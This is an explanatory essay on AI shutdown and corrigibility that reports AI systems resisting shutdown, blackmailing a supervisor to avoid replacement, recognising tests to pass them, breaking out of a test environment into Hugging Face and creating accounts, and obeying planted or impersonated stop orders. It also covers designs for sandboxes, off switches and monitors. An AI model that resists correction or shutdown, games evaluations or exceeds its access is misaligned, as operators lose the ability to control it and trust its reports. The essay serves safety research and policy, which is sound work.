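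On unfamiliar boards, the neutral agents collected 74 per cent of the coin value available for the run length they had chosen, compared with 64 to 67 per cent for conventionally trained agents. Cullen and colleagues also gave four language models written scenarios in which they could influence their shutdown by giving something up. In one, the model is summarising a legal case and has a 65 per cent chance of an early shutdown. It can cut this to 25 per cent by writing a script, but the time this takes will make its summary worse whether the shutdown comes early or late. A neutral agent would refuse to write the script, even though doing so raises the average score from 5.1 to 5.5 because a late shutdown allows better work.

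Compared with conventional training, this training lowered by 5 to 20 percentage points the share of answers in which the model gave something up to influence shutdown. The researchers published these figures in October 2026, after finding that the order of the options had partly caused some of their earlier results. The evidence is encouraging but limited, because a model that answers a written question correctly might behave differently while carrying out a real task.

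Thorstad objects that neutral agents perform worse. In his example, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. A conventionally trained agent learns to press the button and collects both coins on the board, whereas a neutral agent presses it only about half the time. The loss can be arbitrarily large. If the long run offered 100 coins and the short run offered one, an agent that always pressed the button would collect 100, and a neutral agent would average about 50.

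Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a man who reasons that he is better off not paying his taxes, whether or not he goes to jail. The man forgets that not paying makes jail more likely, just as the neutral agent ignores its own influence on how long it runs.

The 74 per cent figure doesn't remove this objection, because it measures the agent only against the best it could have done in the run length it chose. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the average total score would be closer to what people ordinarily mean by usefulness. But an agent trained to maximise that score would prefer longer runs, and so would be liable to resist shutdown.

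Thorstad is right that there is a loss, but its size depends on whether the agent's job includes keeping itself running. If the operators decide how long it runs, an agent that leaves that decision to them loses little. The design therefore relies on operators to extend a run when the work needs it and end it when something goes wrong. If they fail to do either one, a neutral agent has no preference of its own that would make up for it.

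### An agent that wants to be switched off

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) proposes making shutdown the agent's main goal. The agent's second goal is to be useful, which it pursues when it can't get itself switched off. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an earlier version of the idea, a 2016 model by Martin and colleagues. Their agent receives a negative reward in every state except shutdown, where the reward is zero, so it shuts down as soon as it can.

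An agent that could easily reach its off switch would switch itself off instead of working, so Conitzer puts the agent inside two nested sandboxes, with the switch between them. The outer sandbox is as strong as the developers can make it. The inner one is deliberately weak enough that an agent with any worrying ability could get out. For example, the developers could set up a public website that shuts the agent down as soon as anyone visits it, and tell the agent about the site. If the agent gained open access to the internet, or learned to talk people into doing what it wanted, it could switch itself off by visiting the site or persuading someone else to.

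People would then not have to notice the danger or give the order. This is an advantage over the off-switch game, which needs a person who judges well and acts on that judgement. But the agent might do terrible things to get itself switched off. Soares and colleagues feared that it would cause harm to get the button pressed, and Conitzer warns that it might blow up the world, or first launch other AI systems to make sure that it stays off. Giving it a quick and harmless route to the switch reduces its incentive to do such things but does not remove it. People might also come to depend on the agent for years before it found a way to switch itself off.

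Conitzer sets out four assumptions under which developers would never create a dangerous system:

1. Any dangerous level of ability is above some lower level that is already enough to escape the inner sandbox.
2. Before building a dangerous system, the developers test one that can escape but is not yet dangerous.
3. That system escapes and presses the switch immediately.
4. The developers then stop building stronger systems.

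The fourth assumption depends entirely on the developers' restraint. A company whose expensive new model keeps switching itself off would be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again. Conitzer accepts that doing this straight away would make the safeguard pointless. Under this design, nobody has to order the first shutdown, but people still have to keep the model off afterwards.

### Absolute priority for stop orders

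Benavoli and colleagues propose an agent that puts obeying a person's shutdown instruction above everything else. The instruction may be to stop or to keep running. The agent considers how well its options serve its task only when they comply equally with that instruction.

A finite bonus for obedience would not be enough. If the agent gets 100 for obeying an order to stop and 10 for each task it could finish by disobeying, it will obey with nine tasks left and disobey with eleven. An infinite bonus would prevent this but make the agent useless, because infinity plus 3 equals infinity plus 2, so the agent would score good and bad work the same. Comparing options in two stages avoids both problems. It also gives the agent no incentive to shut itself down unasked, because the instruction it must obey is to keep running until someone tells it to stop.

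However, the model takes the person's instruction as given. The agent does equally well at the first stage whether it obeys an instruction to continue or one to shut down, so which instruction it prefers to receive depends on the value of its task. If continuing is worth more, the agent still has a reason to hide its faults to avoid being shut down, so even an agent that always obeys needs a separate safeguard against deception.

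Absolute priorities also work badly for vague or uncertain requirements. Benavoli and colleagues point out that a robot with an absolute rule against killing might refuse to drive a car, since driving always risks a fatal accident. They consider "shut down when told" much more manageable because it is clear and people can plan for its consequences.

This places two demands on the operators. They have to give sensible shutdown orders, because the model assumes that people can be wrong about the task but not about whether they want a shutdown, so the agent has no protection against a foolish order. They also have to provide a safe state for the system to fall back on. An aircraft's autopilot can obey an order to stop because a qualified pilot is there to take over.

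### Should a machine need a reason?

A machine that gives stop orders absolute priority would stop for a bad reason or for none. The off-switch game seems to favour a more selective machine. Take the person who is wrong a quarter of the time and can name a specific fault in 80 per cent of justified stops and 40 per cent of mistaken ones. The robot estimates that obeying all their orders is worth 6.25 on average, ignoring them all is worth 7, and obeying only when they name a specific fault is worth 7.3. Thorstad likewise expects agents to be more likely to honour urgent requests made for good reasons, and cites an experiment in which models stopped resisting a shutdown when they were told the reason for it.

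But these figures hold only if the robot is right that nine in ten of its plans are good. Suppose a fault in its training has made it overconfident, and half its plans are bad. Ignoring all orders is now worth −5, obeying only those with reasons is worth 0.5, and obeying all of them is worth 1.25. The person is no better a judge than before, but the robot needs more correction. Because it still believes that nine in ten of its plans are good, it is no more willing to accept that correction.

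Even this assumes that the robot can still recognise a good reason. The fault that spoiled its plans may also have impaired its judgement of what counts as a fault. A machine that obeys only orders whose reasons it accepts will therefore probably be least obedient when people most need to stop it.

Operators can't always give reasons, either. Their evidence may still be vague, or they may not want a system they suspect of deception to know how they caught it. A robot that has learned to expect reasons would also take their absence as a sign that nothing is wrong. With the same figures, an unexplained order from this person would leave the robot's estimate of the chance that the plan is bad unchanged at 10 per cent. The same order would have raised the estimate to 25 per cent if the robot had not been expecting a reason.

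People might make up reasons to get a machine to shut down. Benavoli and colleagues argue that people have no incentive to lie to a robot that is trying to satisfy their preferences, but an operator whose machine has rejected a true but weak reason would be tempted to try a stronger false one. If operators did this often, their reasons would lose their value as evidence. Every argument about whether to stop would also give a persuasive system more time to talk its operators out of the shutdown.

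It would be better for the machine to check who is giving the order and let people judge whether the order is right. The toddler in the car is a problem of who has access to the switch, and the manufacturer can solve it without teaching the car to assess a toddler's reasons. The machine could still report that it thinks the order is a mistake, as long as it stops anyway. Its operators would then learn what it knows without giving it a veto.

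A drawback of this arrangement is that a machine that stops for any authorised person will also stop for one who is mistaken or corrupt. Stopping a machine unnecessarily usually does less harm than ordering it to do something dangerous, but not when the machine is running a power grid and nobody is ready to take over. As machines obey more reliably, it matters more whether the people who can stop them have good reasons for doing so.

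## How current AI systems behave when told they will be shut down

Researchers can work out in theory what an agent with certain preferences would do about its off switch, but not which preferences a language model acts on. Since 2025, they have tried to find out by giving models a task, letting them learn that a shutdown is coming, and recording what they do next. The results range from almost total resistance to almost total compliance, and some models have shown both, depending on how a sentence or two in their instructions was worded.

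### A shutdown in the middle of a task

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) describes one of the largest experiments, run by the research group Palisade. Over more than 100,000 trials, the researchers gave thirteen large language models a list of maths problems. To get each new problem, the model had to run a command. Partway through, a message warned it that running the command again would shut it down. The researchers counted the model as resisting if it went on to answer later problems, because that meant the shutdown had failed.

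The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown 88 to 95 per cent of the time, according to Thorstad, who reviewed the study. He doesn't find this surprising, because the models had a task to complete and nothing indicated that the shutdown would do anything except interrupt it.

The trials in which the user's message told the model to comply with a shutdown are more informative. With that instruction, the rate of resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of trials when told to comply even if this interfered with its task. Its rate fell to 2 per cent when it was told that shutdown should "take priority over literally any other instruction".

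The position of the instruction also mattered. Developers put a model's standing instructions in a system prompt, which comes before the user's message, and they generally train models to give it more weight than that message. Schlatter and colleagues nevertheless found that most models were more likely to resist shutdown when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt. This is awkward for operators, because the system prompt is the natural place for a rule that should apply to every user.

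Thorstad warns against inferring much about catastrophes from these results. They come from one study of one task, and the models would have done no significant harm by continuing it. Once the researchers had asked the models to comply, resistance was largely limited to Grok 4, which already had a reputation for unusually high safety risks. These points don't remove the risk for a company whose product runs on Grok 4.

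### Confusion or a drive to survive

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, investigated whether the models behaved this way because it was unclear which instruction took priority. They rebuilt the experiment and first tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted anything other than an immediate shutdown as a failure, a stricter standard than Palisade's. When the instructions didn't mention a shutdown, the model complied at once in 7 per cent of 1,000 trials. When the instructions warned it in advance that it must comply, the figure rose to 84 per cent.

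They then changed the instructions, stating that allowing the shutdown took precedence over everything else and explaining that complying meant running the command again. They added the explanation because the model had sometimes run no command at all, apparently treating that as the way to accept a shutdown. With both changes, it complied in every trial. The same wording eliminated resistance in two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, over 500 trials.

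This experiment doesn't establish the claim Thorstad bases on it, that models stopped resisting when they were told the reason for a shutdown (in this case, that a newer system would replace them). Rajamanoharan and Nanda added the news about replacement to the clarified instructions, which had already brought compliance to 100 per cent, so a reason could not have raised it further. They included the news to raise the stakes. If the models had a strong drive to survive, learning that they would be wiped should have made them resist, but they still complied.

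Unfinished work seems to explain much more. All three models complied every time the shutdown order came after they had submitted their answers. Rajamanoharan and Nanda read the reasoning Gemini wrote before acting and found that it looked for ways to finish the task or save its progress, and often considered whether the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. Schlatter and colleagues also blame incomplete tasks, as their paper's title states, so the two teams roughly agree on the cause.

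The experiment therefore provides little evidence of a drive to survive, but the resistance could still be harmful. Like Russell's coffee robot, a model can block a shutdown without such a drive, because it has maths problems to finish. The source of the goal mainly affects how the resistance can be fixed. An operator who gives a model its task can also tell it that shutdown comes first, but that instruction might not override a goal the model had acquired in training.

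Confusion is also a poor explanation for the behavior of Grok 4, which Rajamanoharan and Nanda didn't test. Grok 4 still resisted shutdown two-thirds of the time when told to comply even at the expense of the task, an instruction that leaves little room for misunderstanding. The effect of clarifying the instructions also depends on the wording. In their own version of the experiment, Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well than the ones they had written themselves. Before an emergency, an operator would have to find the right wording and have it in place for every agent.

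### Blackmail to prevent a replacement

*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025), a study published by Anthropic, gave models more opportunity to respond to a planned shutdown before it happened. In the best-known scenario, a model has access to a fictional company's emails, from which it can work out that a supervisor plans to shut it down at 5 p.m. and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic's 2026 follow-up, *Teaching Claude why*, put the model's blackmail rate at up to 96 per cent.

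The 96 per cent figure comes from a scenario that gave the model a deadline, a damaging secret and few ways to object other than blackmail. According to Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, Claude Opus 4 strongly preferred to argue for its continued existence by ethical means, and turned to less ethical ones when the test offered no other option. The figure therefore doesn't measure the chance that an ordinary shutdown will lead to blackmail.

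The blackmail is harder to blame on an unfinished task, though, because most of the models still resorted to it when the researchers gave them no explicit goal and told them that their replacement would have the same priorities. In their written reasoning, some models argued that they had served the company well, so shutting them down must be bad for it. Others doubted the description of the replacement, and some immediately stated that self-preservation was critical. Lynch and colleagues suspected that the blackmail came from a combination of a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning about the company's interests, and distrust of the setup.

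In *The Shadow Self*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested 21 agents in less dramatic workplace scenarios. AI models generated the scenarios, each with a set of tools, some pressure to misbehave and at least one harmless way to deal with the problem. When the pressure was a threat of shutdown or restriction, the agents took a risky action in 15.8 per cent of cases.

This figure counts risky actions of every kind, including deception and the disclosure of private data, so it is not a more realistic estimate of the blackmail rate. Blackmail itself occurred in only 0.3 per cent of the scenarios that could have led to it. The threat of shutdown also led to risky actions less often than the chance to save effort, which did so in 26 per cent of cases. Chen and colleagues think this is probably because developers have paid so much attention to shutdown in safety training.

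They also found that a model can take risky actions more often than it approves of them. When they described a situation to GPT-4.1 and asked whether the risky action was ethical, it approved in 3.25 per cent of cases, but it took such an action in 20 per cent of cases when it had to deal with the situation itself. Cullen and colleagues tested their neutral models with written scenarios, so their results could also fail to show how the models would act.

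### Passing the test

Every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail evaluation, according to *Teaching Claude why*. Anthropic now thinks the blackmail by earlier models came largely from the first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, and that later safety training failed to remove it. Almost all of that safety training was chat. It had been good enough for models that people mostly talked to, but it didn't carry over to agents with tools.

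Anthropic's attempts to fix the problem provide some of the best evidence on whether models apply what they learn to unfamiliar situations. The researchers first trained a model on examples that closely resembled the evaluation, in which an AI system could have misbehaved but didn't. This lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When they rewrote the examples to include deliberation about values and ethics, the rate fell to 3 per cent. They got the same improvement from a much smaller set of examples in which the model advises a person facing an ethical dilemma, though these were quite unlike the evaluation.

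Training a model on examples that resemble a test can also make its test results misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on imitations of the blackmail scenario, and its blackmail rate in the test was near zero. But in situations very unlike its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models, so an operator who had seen only the blackmail results would have thought it safer than it was.

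A model may also behave well because it recognises the test. Anthropic chose not to publish full results from its blackmail tests of Claude Haiku 4.5. The model had shown many clear signs of knowing that they were tests, so the company didn't trust the results to represent what the model would do in a real extreme situation. The software developer Simon Willison quotes this explanation from the system card, Anthropic's report on how it tested the model. The run of perfect scores begins with this same model, so those scores deserve some of the same distrust.

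Newer models haven't made this easier. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model says significantly more often than earlier models did that it is being tested. A few days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning to it that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings.

### Orders that a model can check

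Tests built from real work are harder for models to recognise. Biyani and colleagues replayed recorded programming sessions to seven current models and at various points inserted an order to stop. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or ask for a check of the order's digital signature, which would show whether the order came from the authorised operator.

The 63,000 tests used three sets of sessions. Two came from the standard programming benchmarks SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and the third, SWE-chat, came from recordings of developers at work. The models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3 per cent on all three.

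Biyani and colleagues checked whether the tests were recognisable by asking two other models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. The estimates averaged about 95 per cent for SWE-bench, 98 per cent for Terminal-Bench and 79 per cent for SWE-chat, compared with 81 per cent for transcripts of genuine use. The SWE-chat tests therefore looked no more like tests to the two models than real use did, and most of the models tested still stopped when told to. This is probably the best available evidence that the good results are not just due to models recognising that they are being tested.

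The rates are far below the 88 to 95 per cent that Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade recorded, but the two experiments measure different things. The models in the Palisade experiment could interfere with the mechanism that would shut them down. Biyani and colleagues recorded only how a model responded to a shutdown order, and they blocked any commands it tried to run. They point out that an agent could manipulate its operator into never giving the order and still get a perfect score. Their tests also cover only goals that a model receives in its instructions, so they don't show what it would do for a goal it had picked up in training.

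Unfinished work was also among the reasons models gave for carrying on. On SWE-chat, about a quarter of the failures came with an explanation that put the task first. Kimi K3 was told in one order that its budget was nearly spent, and it wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". An order that cancelled the task produced the fewest failures on all three sets, perhaps because it left nothing to finish. The models' explanations don't prove what caused their behaviour, and about half the failures on SWE-bench came with no explanation.

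Giving a reason for a shutdown order didn't always help. One of the six orders cited an emergency in the company's live systems and the need to free up resources, but models failed to comply with it in 6.1 per cent of tests on Terminal-Bench, close to the highest rate for any order. The models that ignored it usually questioned whether it was genuine. Urgent requests with official-sounding details are a common form of fraud, so a dramatic reason may make an order less believable unless the model checks where the order came from. Most of the models that found an order suspicious on Terminal-Bench didn't ask for that check, and most of those cases came from Qwen.

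Models also sometimes failed to comply after confirming that a shutdown order was valid. On SWE-chat, 61 per cent of the failures came after the model had asked for a check and learned that the signature was valid. In one SWE-bench test, Kimi K3 verified a shutdown order but postponed shutting down because it had finished its fix but not yet submitted it.

Few of the failures on the two standard tests were open refusals. The model usually just issued its next command. An operator who watched only for refusals and postponements would miss most of the agents that hadn't stopped.

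### Stopping for the wrong person

Biyani and colleagues also tested the models without a way to verify an order to stop, and most failed to stop much more often. But a model that ignores an unverified order may be doing what its developers want, because attackers plant instructions in files and web pages, hoping that an agent will follow them. To measure how often models stop when they shouldn't, the researchers also hid orders to stop in data that the agents read during their work, where the right response was to ignore them.

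The table compares the two kinds of mistake on Terminal-Bench. The first two columns show the share of genuine orders that each model failed to obey, and the last shows how many of the 32 planted orders stopped it. The models had no way to check the planted orders.

| Model | Failed to stop, could check the order | Failed to stop, could not check | Stopped by a planted order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
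| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro has a high compliance rate in the second column, but it also stopped four times in five when the order was a line planted in a data file. Claude Fable 5 has a low rate in the same column, yet it obeyed every genuine order it could check and ignored all but one of the planted orders. A single compliance rate therefore can't show whether a model stops only for its operator or for anyone. Each model received only 32 planted orders, so small differences in the last column mean little.

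*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent obeyed an impostor's order to shut down, outside a scripted test. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make a handful of agents misbehave. The agents had email accounts, a chat service and their own machines. One researcher changed their display name to that of an agent's owner and asked for privileged actions. In the channel where the two had already been talking, the agent noticed that the researcher's account number had not changed and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier conversation. There the agent accepted the researcher as its owner and followed orders to shut down, delete its files and hand over administrative access.

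Several researchers tried to impersonate the owner and failed before one succeeded, so the case shows that impersonation can work but not how often. In another case, an outsider persuaded an agent to adopt rules from a document that the outsider could edit. The outsider later added a "security test day" to the rules, and the agent responded by trying to manipulate other agents into shutting down.

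Shapira and colleagues conclude that an agent will remain open to this kind of attack if it relies on how people present themselves, without stronger authentication. Training a model to stop more readily would make the attack easier. The agent in the private channel needed a way to tell its owner from a stranger that didn't depend on remembering the last conversation, and a more obedient model would still have lacked one.

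### Promises to retired models

Most shutdowns have nothing to do with danger. Developers retire old models because keeping them available costs money, and Anthropic's tests suggested that some models object to this as well. In November 2025, the company published its commitments on retired models and gave four reasons for them:

1. Some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse.
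2. Some users value particular models and lose something when these disappear.
3. Researchers can still learn from old models.
4. Models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences that retirement affects. Anthropic called this the most speculative reason.

Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retirement about its development and use, and to record any preferences about future models, though it did not commit to acting on them. In a trial of the process, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement but asked Anthropic to standardise the interviews and give more support to users attached to a retiring model. Anthropic drew up a standard procedure and published a trial version of a support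 page. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

The first reason implies that operators can reduce shutdown resistance by changing what a shutdown involves. Retirement becomes more like a suspension, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* adds that the company hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. This could help with a model that acts as if it objects to being replaced for good, but not with one that carries on because it has a bug to fix. A model would also have to believe the promise, and some models in the blackmail study didn't believe what the company in the scenario told them about their replacement.

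Anthropic's published promise to keep its models' weights makes it harder to ensure that a shutdown lasts. The promise makes no exception for a model that turns out to be dangerous, and it is hard to reconcile with the company's earlier promise to delete weights in some circumstances. If Anthropic withdrew a dangerous model but kept its weights, the model would stay off only as long as nobody stole the weights or decided to run them again.

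## Whether a shutdown order can reach everything that is running

Even if a model would obey any order to stop, copies that don't receive the order will keep running. One engineer can reach every copy of the shop's chatbot, which runs on a few machines. If a large developer runs a model in many places, or the model's weights are public, somebody has to track down the copies, and the danger continues during the search.

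### Carrying out the order

To shut down an AI system, the operator has to find every running copy, reach every company that hosts one, cut off the accounts and tools the system uses, and then keep it off. OpenAI had to do all of this in July 2026, after agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report on the incident includes a detailed timeline, which makes it one of the best records of how long a shutdown takes in practice.

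Finding the copies is hard because a model under development is rarely a single file. Developers save versions, called checkpoints, during training and build other models from them. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down everything that used the family of research models behind most of the intrusion. Two days later, the company stopped all training and use of the main model and others derived from it. Staff then found one more checkpoint from the same family, which had been handling a little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July. They had missed it even though it was on the company's own machines, outside investigators were helping, and executives were following the response.

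Copies and programs on other companies' machines are harder to reach, because the operator can't simply log in and stop them. Perez points out that an agent's developer, the business that deploys it and the company that provides the computers can each stop only part of the system. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in July the agents also got into the environment of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, and an account at another service. OpenAI could end its own test runs on its own authority, but it had to deal with other companies to clear up what the agents had left elsewhere.

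Perez also studied 1,213 incidents of AI harm from a public database, using two language models to classify them. In about 80 per cent, nobody stopped the system. For physical harms and for agents, people mostly lacked the technical means to stop the system, rather than the legal authority. The database includes only harms that somebody noticed and reported, so these figures don't describe AI failures in general, but they suggest that operators often lack a working switch for the systems that can do the most on their own.

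To cut off accounts and tools, the operator needs a complete list of them, and agents can add new ones. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had been using to pass messages. The company had tried a narrower remedy on 5 July, when it took a compromised internal service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and shortly after midnight the agents reached the internet by another route.

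The agents also left behind keys that outlasted them. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found these keys and used them to regain administrator access. Stopping the original agents would not have prevented this unless somebody had also found and cancelled the keys.

The last step is to keep the system off. When Microsoft switched off Tay in 2016, the earlier steps were easy, because the chatbot posted through a single Twitter account and Microsoft controlled every copy. Tay came back a week later because a test could still post to that account. If Microsoft had also revoked the program's access to Twitter, the test could not have posted anything publicly. An agent with hundreds of accounts creates many more chances for this kind of accident. Data centre software can also undo a shutdown, because it often treats an unexpected stop as a crash and restarts the program. An operator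 who stops a copy without changing that setting may find it running again a few seconds later.

### Weights outside the operator's control

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can quickly withdraw the model from its customers. Perez cites a news report that the US government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Such an order could not reach every copy of a model whose weights are public. The developer could stop its own copies and ask websites to remove the weights, but anyone who had already downloaded them could keep running the model.

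According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse during the July incident. They first tried commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. The staff then used GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, on their own machines, where its developer could not have stopped them from using it.

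This was a good use of a model that nobody else could switch off, but an attacker would benefit from the same independence. When Hugging Face published its disclosure, it didn't know which model had attacked it and thought it might be one with public weights. If so, there might have been no company to ask for a shutdown. Whoever was running the agents could have stopped them, but anyone else would have had to find the machines first.

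Large models need expensive chips, so the places that can run one are fewer than the people who have downloaded it. This limit is getting weaker. One reader who commented on the disclosure said that four of NVIDIA's Spark computers, which fit on a desk, could run GLM-5.2.

Theft has much the same effect as publication, except that the developer may not know that another copy exists. A thief has no reason to obey a shutdown order and good reason to hide the machine. A cloud company could still stop the copy by closing the thief's account, for example, or the police could seize the hardware. But someone would have to tell them where to look, and the developer may not know either.

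### How long the danger lasts

The length of time for which people are exposed to a dangerous system is the sum of three parts:

exposure = detection time + decision time + execution time

Exposure is the sum of detection time, decision time and execution time. Detection time runs from the start of the dangerous behaviour until somebody notices it, decision time from then until somebody gives the order to stop, and execution time from the order until the last copy has stopped. Dividing exposure this way makes it easy to see how much each stage adds. Harm doesn't always grow steadily with exposure, since an agent may do none for a week and then a great deal in an hour.

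According to Perez, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages in the July incident, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were trying to do well on a test of their hacking ability. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a coordinated hack that lasted several days.

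Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, through monitoring that uses AI to pick out suspicious signals. The agents compromised parts of its systems between Saturday 11 July and Monday 13 July. Staff closed the route the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and cancelled the stolen credentials. Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend may have delayed its response.

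This ended the intrusion at Hugging Face, but the agents were still running at OpenAI six days later. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged strange activity inside the company. Responders traced the activity to the tests and found some Hugging Face credentials, which they asked Hugging Face to cancel. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI realised on 20 July, four days after the public announcement, that its own agents were responsible, when it learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled the credentials.

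OpenAI's detection took about eleven and a half days, from shortly after midnight on 8 July, when the agents first reached the internet after the tests resumed, to the alert at 12:03 on 19 July. Investigating the alert and deciding to act took another 5 hours and 34 minutes, until responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. During that time, the agents gained control of more of OpenAI's own systems. Agents also solved one of the challenges in the test three minutes before responders began stopping the runs.

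Execution is harder to time because it depends on what counts as finished. OpenAI had blocked new runs of the test by 20 July, reported the model family shut down by 23 July, and stopped the last known checkpoint on 29 July. Measured to the last of these dates, execution took about ten days, almost as long as detection. But that last checkpoint may have been harmless, and most of the danger had probably passed by 20 July.

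The split between detection time and decision time is also debatable. A monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June, the day after agents first gained administrator access to an internal service. Responders linked the alert to the test and to the agents' improvised message board, but the on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop. If that alert counts as detection, OpenAI detected the problem in about a day and took 22 days to order a stop. A faster shutdown mechanism would not have shortened those 22 days, because nobody had ordered a stop.

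### What a 35-second halt changes

OpenAI has since tried to shorten all three parts. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the activity. The burden of proof is therefore on those who want to continue, whereas on 27 June the on-call staff could let the test run without proving that it was safe.

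In November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. Each time a job needs more output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if a monitor or a person has marked it as stopped. OpenAI's *Control Room* gives 35 seconds as the maximum time to halt a model's output after a decision to intervene. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, the delay arises because the software briefly stores recent permissions, and OpenAI is working to make the halt immediate. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the software refuses every request.

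The table compares the July incident with these targets, and then with the same targets if the monitoring system takes a day to raise an alert.

| Case | Detection | Decision | Execution | Execution as a share of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 incident | 11.5 days | 5.6 hours | About 10 days, to the last known checkpoint | About 45% |
| OpenAI's later targets | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 35 seconds | About 1% |
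| Later targets, but detection takes a day | 24 hours | 30 minutes | 35 seconds | About 0.04% |

If detection takes a day, the total exposure is 88,235 seconds, and the halt accounts for 35 of them. Halving the detection time would save 12 hours, far more than making the halt instantaneous.

A day is not an especially pessimistic assumption. The 30-minute target for alerts is counted only from when the monitoring system picks something up, so it doesn't limit how long an agent can misbehave unnoticed. OpenAI says in its technical report that the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The breach came about three days after the agents first reached the internet, so detection could still have taken up to two days. OpenAI also made this estimate when it already knew what to look for.

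Control Room's list of jobs may be more useful than its speed. It tracks every research job that uses a model, so staff could start there when looking for a forgotten checkpoint. OpenAI already uses it for all research with its most advanced models and is extending it to other research. OpenAI's public products use a separate system.

However, Control Room stops the model but not everything the model has started. A program that an agent has already launched could keep running without further input from the model. A stolen copy of the model on somebody else's machine would not need permission from Control Room to run.

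Some dangers also develop faster than people can respond. Perez imagines an agent that sells a person's investments before they have finished reading the confirmations. An hour would be far too long to stop it, and even 35 seconds may be too long. Perez compares this to braking. A train needs a certain amount of time to stop from a given speed, so a speed limit keeps it slow enough to stop in time. The equivalent for an agent is a limit on what it can do before anyone intervenes, such as a cap on the value of its trades.

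OpenAI has done something similar with its training runs. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, covers the company's safeguards from training to public release. A Japanese news report on these safeguards, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), says that OpenAI now trains its models without an internet connection, and that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For that one trigger, deciding whether to stop takes almost no time. The drawback is that nobody can check for a false alarm first, which is easier to accept for a training run than for a service that other people rely on.

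### Perez's four kinds of stop

Perez compares AI agents with three older kinds of machinery to explain why a faster stop is often not better, although most of the above assumes it is.

An escalator is the simplest case because the danger is visible, anyone nearby can press the button, and pressing it usually makes people safer. But an emergency stop is abrupt and can throw riders off their feet. When there was no emergency, Washington's transit authority used a gentler stop that brought the steps to rest within 60 inches. It also avoided publicising the emergency buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them, and put up prominent signs only after an escalator strangled a rider.

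After the fatal escalator accident near Boston in February 2026, the transit authority there ran a campaign telling riders to use the stop buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes, compared with more than twenty in February. One case can't prove that the campaign was responsible, but the quicker response didn't require a faster switch.

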